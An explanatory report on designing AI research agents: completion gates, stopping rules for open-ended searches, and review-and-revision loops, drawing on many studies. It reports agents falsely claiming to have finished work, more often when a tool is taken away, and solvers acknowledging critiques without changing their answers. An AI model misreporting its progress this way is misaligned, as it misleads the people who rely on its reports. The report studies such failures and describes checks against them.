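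A false completion occurs when the agent stops and claims to be finished while the valid count is below N. Cai and colleagues call it premature stopping if the agent stops or turns to the user for help before reaching N, without claiming to be finished. Both leave the work undone, but a false completion also misinforms the reader.

For example, a client asks for 40 relevant court cases. The agent submits 40 entries and reports that it has found 40. Five entries repeat earlier ones, and the verifier rejects three of the remaining 35 as irrelevant. The valid count is 32, so the agent's claim is a false completion. Cai and colleagues measure such an error as the gap between the reported and valid counts, divided by the target, which here is (40 − 32) / 40, or 20%.

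### How reliably agents report their own progress

Many agent systems let the model decide when to stop. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether models' reports of their own progress justify this. They gave an agent simulated customer-service tasks and required it to end every message with a label for its current stage. They determined the correct label without using the agent's, by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the simulated system.

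GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct label for the task's stage at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything, and 87% to 89% of the time once the task was complete. While the work was under way, they were correct only 6% to 12% of the time. Most of the wrong labels mid-task named an earlier stage, but the five systems that did worst mid-task labelled the task as complete in 10% to 18% of their errors.

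Some newer models had the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra identified the stage correctly 100% of the time in mid-task but only 48% of the time after completion, when its errors all named an earlier stage. An organisation relying on its reports would pay for work on tasks that were already complete. The model had also wrapped its labels in a format that the original checking program rejected, so it scored 0% at every stage until Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. A surprising score of zero is therefore a reason to inspect the checking program before blaming the agent.

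Circumstances can change these reports even when the agent has made the same progress. In a second set of scheduling and customer-support tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Claims that the whole task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. They made both changes together, so either one could be mainly responsible. Research agents face similar situations when a search tool fails or the lead agent gives part of a job to a different sub-agent. The lead agent should mark such a step as unfinished until a result arrives.

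*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, including repairing software and reproducing experiments, usually with a limit of 90 minutes per task. Only 50 of the 782 runs succeeded. The paper gives causes for 660 of the 732 failures. In 518 of those cases (79%), time ran out while the agent was still working, and in 124 (19%), the agent stopped by itself.

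They call only 14 of these early stops "false finishes", because they reserve the term for runs that earned at least 75% of the available marks. Cai and colleagues' definition would count any stop with an unfounded claim of completion, so the number could be much higher. On one legal task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left, having earned 80% to 87% of the marks. When several models stop at the same point, the brief may have made the task look finished, and rewriting the brief could help more than changing the model.

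### Gates that ignore the agent's own report

When an agent reports that it has finished, a completion gate checks the work itself before accepting the claim. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a gate into an agent that operates desktop programs. The system keeps a list of requirements, each marked pending, verified or invalidated. Only a verifier, separate from the parts that plan and act, can change an entry, and it must first examine evidence such as a file, a web address or the cells of a spreadsheet.

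One task was to fill in the host cities of three machine learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, or 21 cells. The agent reported that it was done with 8 of the 21 filled. The gate rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were there. A version without the gate left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one of them and ran out of steps. This is a single example, but it shows that the gate has to check what the cells contain, since a gate that only counted filled cells would have accepted the search query as a city.

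The verifier makes mistakes too. Wu and colleagues compared its final decisions with the benchmark's own checker on 354 runs. It accepted 81% of the complete runs, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. Its overall score (an F1 of 0.76) implies that about 28% of the runs it accepted were incomplete. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, they judged the verifier mainly responsible for 30% of them. Sometimes it accepted weak evidence or missed that a later action had undone earlier work. A revision can also undo earlier work in a report, for instance by deleting a section that has already passed, so the gate should run again after every revision.

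A gate can stop an agent from quitting early but can't make it productive. Cai and colleagues showed this by having agents collect 10 to 100 items from software projects or complete 3 to 20 small data-checking tasks. They ran each agent without a gate, with a gate, and with a gate plus a program that tracked progress. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in two agent systems.

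| Task and system | No gate | Gate only | Gate and progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting items, system A | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Collecting items, system B | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Data checks, either system | 0% | 0% | 25% |

In the data-checking tasks, every run with only a gate used its entire budget. When system B collected items with only a gate, about 74% of its submissions repeated earlier ones. The tracking program for collecting items stores each submission and each page of search results the agent has seen. It removes duplicates, and if the agent repeats a search, it supplies the next unseen page. With GPT-4.1, removing duplicates alone did no better than the gate alone, at about 39%, while the full tracking program reached 72%.

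Reminding agents to track their own progress doesn't seem to be a good substitute for having a program track it. Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks when the target was 50 items, but only three of nine when it was 100. Telling the agents to keep a checklist of accepted items, past searches and the number of items remaining didn't change these results. For a research agent, it is therefore safer to have a program keep the list of companies done and searches tried, and show it to the agent at each step.

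Most of these experiments involved code, customer service or office software, not research. The conference table is the closest to a research task, because the agent had to look up its answers on the web. The mechanisms should also apply to research questions with a countable answer, such as naming every board member in a group of companies, but the percentages may not.

### When to stop an open-ended search

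For many research questions, such as whether an oil producer's advantage will last, neither the client nor the agent can say in advance how many relevant facts exist. A verifier can confirm that a particular fact is sound, but not that nothing important is missing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a check during the work, so it doesn't directly apply when only a person can judge progress at the end. An organisation has to use a substitute, and the obvious ones fail in different ways.

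| Stop when | How it stops too early | How it stops too late |
|---|---|---|
| Every item on a required list has an answer | The list omits something important, or the agent fills an item with thin text | An item has no findable answer |
| Several searches in a row yield nothing new | The searches resemble one another | New pages repeat old facts and count as new |
| The budget runs out | The question was harder than expected | The agent keeps searching because it has budget left |

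A list of required items lets organisations check part of the answer to an open question by counting. For the oil producer, the list might include the firm's costs, the costs of three named competitors and at least two threats to the firm's advantage. The gate checks that each item has a finding and a source. The rubric can supply these items, but the list will then miss whatever the rubric omits, which may be a lot if the rubric is based on a single earlier report. The agent must be able to mark an item as "searched and not found", or it may search forever or invent an answer. The gate should accept that entry only with a record of several different searches, so that the agent can't use it to skip the work.

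The agent can stop when its searches yield nothing new, which can show that it has exhausted a line of enquiry, including one that nobody thought to put on the list. If each new search has a 30% chance of finding something that is still missing, three searches in a row will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and it takes nine to bring this below 5%. Even nine may mean little if the agent only rearranges the same words, because the search engine will keep returning the same pages. The agent should vary its terms, types of source and point of view, and run at least one search for evidence against its current conclusion. It should count a result as new only if it adds a fact or an independent origin, because otherwise copied articles could keep the search going.

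Two sub-agents that search separately can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one finds 20 relevant sources, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the second has found half of the first one's sources. If it has also found about half of everything, there are 30 relevant sources in all:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two sub-agents have found 25 sources, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that their searches are independent and that every source is equally easy to find. If both sub-agents use the same search engine and start with its top results, they might have 14 sources in common. They would then have found 21 sources between them, and the same formula would estimate a total of about 21, so the search would look complete when it was not. A large estimated gap is therefore a good reason to continue, but a small one is weak evidence that the search is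 complete.

A budget limits the searches, tokens or time that an agent can use. Every system needs one, because the other two rules can fail to stop a search. But an agent can reach the limit long before the work is done. In Li and colleagues' test, the runs that ran out of time had earned an average of only 10% to 35% of the marks, depending on the model. The agent should keep part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for writing and checking, or it may gather good evidence but never produce a report. A larger budget also carries a risk, because Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as the number of tool calls rose.

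The three rules work best together. The required list sets the minimum, the search rule determines when to leave each line of enquiry, and the budget sets the maximum. None of the studies above tested this combination on open research questions, so an organisation should try it on past questions for which it already has a good report, and count how many of that report's findings the agent had reached when it stopped.

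The system should also record which rule ended the run and print it in the report, along with any items still open. If the agent ran out of budget before it reached the third competitor, the client will know that nobody examined that firm and won't assume from its absence that it poses no threat.

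## Designing the review loop

In a review loop, a reviewer critiques a draft, the writing agent revises the draft, and the reviewer checks it again. An organisation has to decide whether the reviewer works in the session that produced the draft or in a new one, and whether it is the same model as the writing agent or a different one. It also has to decide what the reviewer sees, what it may do to the draft, and how many rounds of review to allow.

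### Critique and Council

In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the research agent in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, and made it the default. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes how it works. One model plans the research, searches and writes a draft. A second model checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source, and then writes the final report.

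Microsoft compared Critique with the single-model version of Researcher on DRACO's 100 tasks, running each task five times. Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" searches.

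These are the seller's own measurements, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge for all the scores. Critique uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and models tend to rate their own writing higher than other text, so the judge may have been generous. The comparison also can't show that a second model was necessary, because Critique did work that the single model didn't do. A second pass by the same model might have brought similar gains. The reviewed reports still fell well short of the rubric. Critique scored about 57%, based on its 7.0-point lead over Perplexity's agent, which scored 50.4% with the same judge.

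Council, the other feature, has an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. This can turn up evidence that a single writer did not find and that a reviewer reading only that writer's draft could easily miss. The user also sees disagreements that Critique would resolve without showing the user. But the organisation pays for the research twice, the user may have to read two reports, and agreement between them means little if both models relied on the same pages.

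### Same session or a fresh one

The simplest review is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, to check what it has just written. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tried this with five research agents, asking each to reflect on and revise its report. Coverage of the required content rose noticeably for only one agent, by about 3.6 points on average. The share of cited claims supported by their sources fell for all four agents whose citations the researchers scored.

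One possible reason is the self-correction blind spot, which Tsui (2025) measured in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the share of corrections that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in own reply / correction rate in user's message)

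A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that the models were often able to correct these errors.

A fresh session might avoid the blind spot, because the model would read the draft as if somebody else had written it. But the benefit for real drafts is probably much smaller than one would expect from the 64.5% figure. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The test also measured whether a model corrects itself while still writing. A request to review the draft may work like "Wait" and remove part of the blind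 spot even in the same session. And the 14 models were not reasoning models, which are trained on far more examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fresh sessions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, including computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. A program compared the findings with the list of planted errors and calculated F1, which combines precision and recall:

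F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical reviewer of ENISA's 492 footnotes has a recall of 77% and a precision of 67%, which gives an F1 of 71%. A reviewer that flagged every footnote would have perfect recall but an F1 of 10%, because only 26 of its 492 flags would be right.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 28.6% |
| Same session | 27.1% |
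| Fresh session, draft and original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.7% |

Song originally reported a score of 24.6% for a single same-session review and a statistically significant advantage for the fresh session. While rechecking the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they might not be genuine model output. Without that run, the same-session score rises to 27.1%, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs.

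The advantage of a fresh session over a second review in the same session remained after the correction. However, that comparison is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions mostly produced reviews in English and the others produced them in Korean. A fresh session is still a sensible default, because the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens instead of a conversation of 50,000 or more, and nothing in these results suggests that it does worse. But organisations shouldn't expect it to find many more errors than a single self-review.

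### Same model or another

A different model might catch errors that the writing model tends to miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to three other models. GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 32.3%, but its lead over the fresh session of Claude was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored only 24.0%. A weak second model therefore seems no better than the writing model in a fresh session.

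One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The two models may have different weaknesses, or GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures measure only recall, and a second reviewer also adds false findings.

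The results varied with the kind of text. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%, and every arrangement with a different model beat every arrangement with Claude. Research reports are more like tutorials than code, so the tutorial result is a reason to try a different model if the organisation has access to a strong one. But Song used only ten tutorials and did not test the difference for statistical significance.

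A small trial gives some further support. It used analyses of 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Three rounds of reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the 43 known errors in the analyses, compared with 55.8% for Claude. Precision was between 12.7% and 15.5% for every reviewer, so roughly six out of seven findings did not match a known error. Somebody has to sort through the findings before anyone acts on them.

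A second model can also wrongly report an error because it lacks information. In a keyword search of 1,995 false findings by the other models, Song identified 136 that wrongly said a tool or feature didn't exist. A reviewer with less information about recent events than the writing agent could make the same mistake about a new company or law. It should therefore have to search before claiming that something doesn't exist.

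### What the reviewer sees

Song's reviewers did not clearly benefit from seeing the original request. Claude scored lower with it than without it in a fresh session, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way, and the two Gemini models did slightly better without the request. Song suggests that reviewers who can't check a text against its requirements have to judge it on its own merits.

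The reviewer of a research report, however, needs the brief to check whether the agent misread it. The reviewer also needs the passages that support the claims, which Song's review prompts did not include. Without those passages, it can only assess whether a claim sounds plausible.

The reviewer doesn't need the writing agent's conversation, including its reasons for choosing a source and its assurances that it has checked the figures. These could persuade the reviewer to accept the draft for reasons that aren't in it. To keep the benefit of an unprompted reading, the reviewer can first read only the report and list what looks wrong, then receive the brief, rubric and sources. Song did not test this order, but it is easy to try.

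### Whether the reviewer may comment, rewrite or block

If the reviewer can only comment, the writing agent controls the revisions and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Microsoft's Critique avoids this by letting the reviewing model write the final report. Microsoft describes this as strengthening the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but in practice the reviewer is the author of the final version. If it introduces an error or drops a qualification, Microsoft's description includes no later step that would catch the change.

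Rewriting a whole report is risky even when the request is small. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to add one missing point to their own reports, the agents made at least 90% of the additions but lost or weakened 24% to 39% of the points they had already covered. Even when asked to change only the format, they damaged 14% to 28% of those points. A separate reviewing model may do better or worse, but having it propose replacements for particular passages is safer than having it rewrite the whole report. A program can then compare the two versions and flag any change outside those passages.

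A reviewer should be able to block a report on fewer grounds than it can comment on. It might block only for a fault on the organisation's list, such as a recommendation with no supporting source, and only if it quotes the passage and explains the fault. Advice about style or extra analysis should stay optional. The reviewer's own severity labels are a poor basis for blocking. In Song's experiment, models reviewing another model's work labelled 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones.

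The United Nations University (UNU) describes a system that divides the work differently, using agents to score large collections of academic papers but not to rewrite them. A Specialist agent reads each paper once per criterion and supports its scores with quotations. An Editor agent combines the results into one review with an overall score and a recommendation. UNU runs this process at least twice with different models, and a program lists the papers that received conflicting recommendations. A Judge agent then reads each of those papers and the conflicting reviews, chooses one review and explains why.

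Giving the Specialist one criterion at a time should make it harder for a good overall impression to hide a particular fault. Using the Judge only for conflicts saves money, but a paper that both models get wrong is not checked again. If each model accepts 40% of faulty papers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 16% of the faulty papers, and none of those will reach the Judge. The share will be higher if both models tend to miss the same faults. Two models can also make the same recommendation for incompatible reasons, so a research team copying this design should compare their verdicts on each criterion as well.

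The system's optional Fact-Checker is similarly limited. It looks only for certain suspicious claims, such as a paper's claim to be the first study of its subject, and by default makes at most ten searches per review. A "fact-checked" label on the output would therefore not mean that every claim had been verified.

### How many rounds

In human peer review, a reviewer often asks questions and looks again after reading the answers. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether this helps a model. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same kind of material as before, 30 pieces with 150 planted errors. In the full version of the second round, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them, and a fresh reviewer received the draft with the questions and answers. In two other versions, the second reviewer received only the questions or only the draft. Findings from both rounds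 counted towards the score.

| Review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Second round with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second round with the draft only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

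All the figures are averages per piece. One round scores higher here than in Song's first experiment because the program for matching findings to planted errors had improved. With questions and answers, the second round added 0.37 correct findings and 3.24 false ones, or about nine false findings for each correct one. In half of the pieces, it found no new planted errors.

Song's main explanation is false-positive pressure. The first round finds the obvious errors, and a reviewer that has to look again produces speculative findings because there are few real errors left that it can detect. In one piece of code, the first round found three planted errors. The second round added seven findings, but only one was correct. The others included style suggestions and hypothetical problems.

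The other explanation is review target drift, in which the reviewer starts to criticise the conversation instead of the draft. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were about the author's answers. Song had asked the reviewer to check those answers, then changed the instruction to say they were only for reference. The change reduced the average number of false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5.

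The nine-to-one ratio probably makes a second round look worse than it is. The program counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it identified a real fault that the writing model had made by accident. As the planted errors run out, such findings could make up a larger share of the remaining findings. Song checked 20 borderline findings by hand and judged all of them false, but that is a small sample. The scoring also penalised repeated findings, which a program could merge. Without that penalty, the averages suggest F1 would still fall with a second round, but by less, from about 41% to 37%. The results come from one author, one model and short texts without cited sources, so the ratio could be quite different for research reports.

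F1 also gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but an organisation may not consider them equally bad. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false finding, and there are nine for every extra error found, dismissing them takes 45 minutes per extra error. That is too long to spend catching a spelling mistake in an internal memo, but worthwhile for catching a wrong drug dose. If nobody screens the findings and the writing agent acts on all of them, the false ones can damage correct text.

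Song recommends that organisations wanting more than one review run separate reviews side by side. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two of three reviews gave an F1 of 39.3%. This was better than a second round but only slightly above the 37.6% for a single review, and it took three times as many reviews. Voting also discards errors that only one reviewer noticed, and catching those is the main reason to add a different model. It makes more sense to require agreement when false findings would do serious harm, and to keep every finding when missing an error would be worse.

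A second review is more likely to help if it has a different task from the first. Song used fresh sessions to check the draft of *Cross-Context Review* itself. The first found 15 errors, mostly in numbers and structure. A later one focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 listed had wrong or invented author names. The first published version still credited Tsui with figures that Song later found were not in Tsui's paper.

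In Song's experiment, nobody corrected the draft between rounds. In an ordinary review loop, the second reviewer sees a new version, and the evidence on such loops is more mixed. *HLER* (2026) describes a system of agents that carries out economic research and revises its papers after review. Over 12 runs, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 to 5.9 after one revision, and final drafts averaged 6.3. Clarity improved most, by 2.1 points, while novelty rose by only 0.3. But the agent that wrote the critiques also gave the scores, so scores may have risen partly because the papers came to match what that agent rates highly.

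In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) had AI agents list the weaknesses of machine learning papers. When a judge model gave an agent's list a low score, the agent received feedback and tried again. With GPT-4o mini, the first round of feedback raised 15 of 16 average scores for qualities such as depth and originality. The second round lowered 12 of the 16, and five ended up lower than they had been without feedback.

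Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, did worse after feedback, with its lists covering 53.83% of the weaknesses named by the papers' authors and peer reviewers, down from 66.45%. Al Azher and colleagues think the feedback led the model to polish its existing points instead of looking for new ones. The result for GPT-4o mini is less reliable because the same model wrote the lists, gave the feedback and scored the results. Both models are also old, so the study is better evidence that extra rounds can do harm than that one round is always right.

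A reasonable starting rule is one full review for each version of a draft. After a revision, the next review should check whether the writing agent fixed the faults and whether anything else changed, without searching the whole report again for something to criticise. The reviewer's instructions should allow "no new faults" as an answer, which might reduce the pressure to report faults that aren't there, though Song didn't test this. If the report still fails after one or two revisions, a person should decide what to do with it.

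## What review fails to correct

Finding an error is only the first of four steps in correcting it. KPMG's study, for example, cited a story about human employees as evidence of AI agents at KPN. To correct this, a reviewer has to notice that the claim is wrong and correctly explain why, and the writing agent then has to act on the critique and get the revision right. If the reviewer only calls the citation vague, the agent may add a title and date and leave the false claim in place. If the reviewer explains the fault correctly but the agent substitutes another story that doesn't mention AI agents, the claim is still unsupported.

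Small losses at each step of a review add up. If 10 of a report's 60 claims are wrong and each of four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the review will correct about four of the ten (10 × 0.8⁴), even though the reviewer would score 80% on a test of recall.

Review can also introduce errors. If the reviewer rejects 5% of the 50 sound claims and the agent acts on 80% of those rejections, it will change two sound claims and may get both wrong. The report would then have only about two fewer errors than before the review.

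An organisation can sort every revision by its result. A repair corrects an error, damage introduces an error into something that was right, and a miscorrection replaces one error with another.

net gain = repairs − damage

Miscorrections don't affect the net gain, but each one uses up a revision and can make a faulty claim look fixed.

### One hundred mathematics problems

Tanveer counted these results for three reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. The reviewers were the same Gemini model, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model that could solve almost none of the problems. They judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. After each rejection, Gemini received the critique and revised its solution once. A program compared the answers with the known ones, so the scores did not depend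 on a judge model.

| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right solutions rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected, but answer unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers at the end | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Self-review found 85% of the errors and gpt-oss-20b found 56%, but gpt-oss-20b produced twice the net gain. An organisation that chose its reviewer by recall would have picked the one with the smaller gain. Precision was a better guide, at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and 69% for self-review. The 56% is a minimum because it counts reviews cut off by a token limit as acceptances.

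The gain of 12 from review by gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance. Self-review's gain of 6 could be due to chance, and so could the gap between the two reviewers' final scores. The difference in false rejections is much more certain. Self-review rejected 17 correct solutions that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

Self-review did little damage only because Gemini left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. If it had changed all 18, the final score would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43, lower than with no review. Tanveer calls leaving rejected answers unchanged "revision inertia" and warns that it can make a bad reviewer look safe.

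But Gemini responded to critiques selectively. It changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected (78%) but only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%), perhaps because it reworked those problems and reached the same answers. The 43 is therefore a worst case, but it is still a good reason not to tell a writing agent to follow every critique, since that would remove the selectivity that kept the damage low.

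The wording of a critique is a poor guide to whether the critique is right. In one case, Gemini reviewed its own correct answer of 17, rejected it with an argument about a geometry theorem, and changed it to 7. In another, Llama 3.1 8B praised a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133. Llama's reviews roughly doubled the number of tokens used and changed no answers.

### What the pilot can show about reports

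The experiment shows that a reviewer can find more errors and still help less. Its counting method works for any kind of text, but its rates may not apply to research reports, for three reasons.

Nearly half of the solutions in this test were wrong, so self-review had plenty to repair. It corrected 9 of 48 wrong solutions and introduced errors into 3 of 52 right ones. At the same rates, in a report where only 3 of 60 claims are wrong, it would correct about 0.6 claims and introduce errors into about 3.3, leaving the report worse than before. Self-review at these rates helps only if more than about 24% of the claims are wrong. gpt-oss-20b introduced no errors into the 52 right answers, but this is limited evidence, because a reviewer that damages 5.6% of right answers on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of damaging none of 52. On the report's 57 right claims, that rate would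 mean about three new errors.

Another reason is that each problem had a single right answer, so any change to a right answer made it wrong. In a report, an agent can reword a true sentence without making it false. But revising one passage of a report can harm other passages, which could not happen when the problems were separate.

A reviewer can check a mathematical solution by working through it, but needs evidence from outside the draft to check a claim about a company's costs.

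Research agents can lose about as much as they gain when they revise their own reports without guidance. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three versions of an agent revise their reports on 50 DRACO tasks. With no guidance on what to improve, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version met 199 criteria it had previously missed but lost 198 it had previously met. The GPT-4.1 version had a net gain of 13 criteria out of nearly 2,000. Some of these changes may be inconsistent verdicts by the judge model, but the net gain was close to zero either way.

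Revision can also damage parts of a report that the reviewer never mentioned. When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's agent to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations. They also had a separate model with web search do the revising. For reports by OpenAI's agent that needed one more point, this reduced the share of existing points lost or weakened from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 22.2 when the agent revised its own reports. An organisation should therefore count repairs and damage separately for content and citations, or it could mistake a revision method that preserves more content but weakens citations for a clear improvement.

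### When the writer ignores a correct critique

Critique uptake is whether the writing agent changes its work in response to a critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one arrangement, a planner divided up the problem, a solver answered it and a reviewer sent critiques to the solver. In the other, three equal agents discussed a shared answer, which any of them could revise and all had to approve.

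| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of critiques | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Right answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The separate reviewer was right more often but had much less effect. In one case it supplied the correct answer, and the system still submitted the old one. Part of the difference in effect comes from the rules, since agents who share an answer can change it themselves, while a separate reviewer has to persuade a solver to change it. The shared discussion also used about 54% more tokens, and its agents gave in to false alarms more often.

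Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered uptake from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems right on first submission from 72.8% to 71.0%. The solver could satisfy the instruction by writing an acknowledgement and leaving its answer unchanged. When Yang and colleagues instead put the critique directly into the material the solver was working from, 74.5% of first submissions were right. Measured uptake was 22.7%, still lower than in the original arrangement, so uptake can't fully explain the improvement.

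When an agent revises a research report, a program should compare the text before and after revision instead of relying on the agent's statement that it has dealt with a critique. For each critique, the agent can return either a changed passage or a refusal with a reason and a source. It needs the option to refuse because some critiques will be wrong. If it refuses a critique of a claim that the conclusion depends on, someone other than the writing agent should decide the matter.

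### When the revision is wrong too

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied what happened when five models changed their answers to mathematics and science questions, either in a debate among three copies of a model or when one model reviewed its own answers. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

Tanveer describes this range as the failure rate after a reviewer flags an error, but Nilayam and colleagues recorded a "detection" whenever an answer changed, whatever the reason. By the same measure, in Tanveer's experiment, 74% of the changes after self-review were wrong, as were 50% of the changes after review by gpt-oss-20b. High rates are unsurprising because models mostly reconsider questions they find hard.

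Accuracy can rise even when most changes are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score the same. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that extra agents or rounds can't improve accuracy in that case, but this doesn't follow. In their own debates on a hard mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Even if majority voting among the agents explains the rise, as they think, accuracy still improved while most changes were wrong.

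Their figures are less useful for estimating damage. They report that under 2% of changes were to answers that had been right. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 21.7% of them, and 34% of the changes were right. That should have raised accuracy by up to 7.4 points, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Unless unreadable answers account for the difference, GPT-4.1 must have changed about 9.4% of all its answers from right to wrong, which is more than 40% of the changes it made.

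A revision can fail even when the critique is perfect. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked 19 models to write short texts that met strict rules, such as an exact word count or a particular word in a particular position. After each draft, a program listed every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

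The strongest models now have little trouble making precisely specified corrections, at least in short texts. An organisation that uses a cheaper model to revise reports should run a similar test first. Critiques of research are also seldom this exact, because a program that can count surplus words can't list everything wrong with a forecast of oil prices.

In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model returned an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation made two small models much more likely to stop repeating drafts, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 percentage points. A review loop should therefore stop when a program detects that the agent has returned a draft unchanged after a request for changes, unless the agent has given a reason for refusing.

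### Self-correction research since 2024

Much of the doubt about self-review goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), by Jie Huang and colleagues. According to Tanveer's summary, they found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback did not improve it and often made it worse. Later findings have been more mixed.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on sets of about 100 questions each. Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own answer, improved the average score by 1 to 22 points on all six sets for which the paper reports a result. Part of the largest gain may come from fixing unusable answers, because the starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would give if the questions had their usual four options.

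Feedback from outside the model was generally more dependable. The clearest evidence comes from Reflexion, a method in which a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, which Tie and colleagues tested with and without tools. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, accuracy was 80.8% with no correction, 69.5% with Reflexion alone and 88.0% with Reflexion and tools. But CRITIC, which bases its critiques on tool results, lowered scores on school mathematics by 9 points.

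Developers can also train models to correct themselves. According to Jiang and colleagues, SCoRe does this by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for good results over several attempts. The trained methods that Tie and colleagues tested mostly did worse than the others, perhaps because they used small models and narrow training data. Developers have since trained research agents this way. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a verifier that checks partial and final answers with web tools and has the agent redo any step that fails. The corrected runs become training examples.

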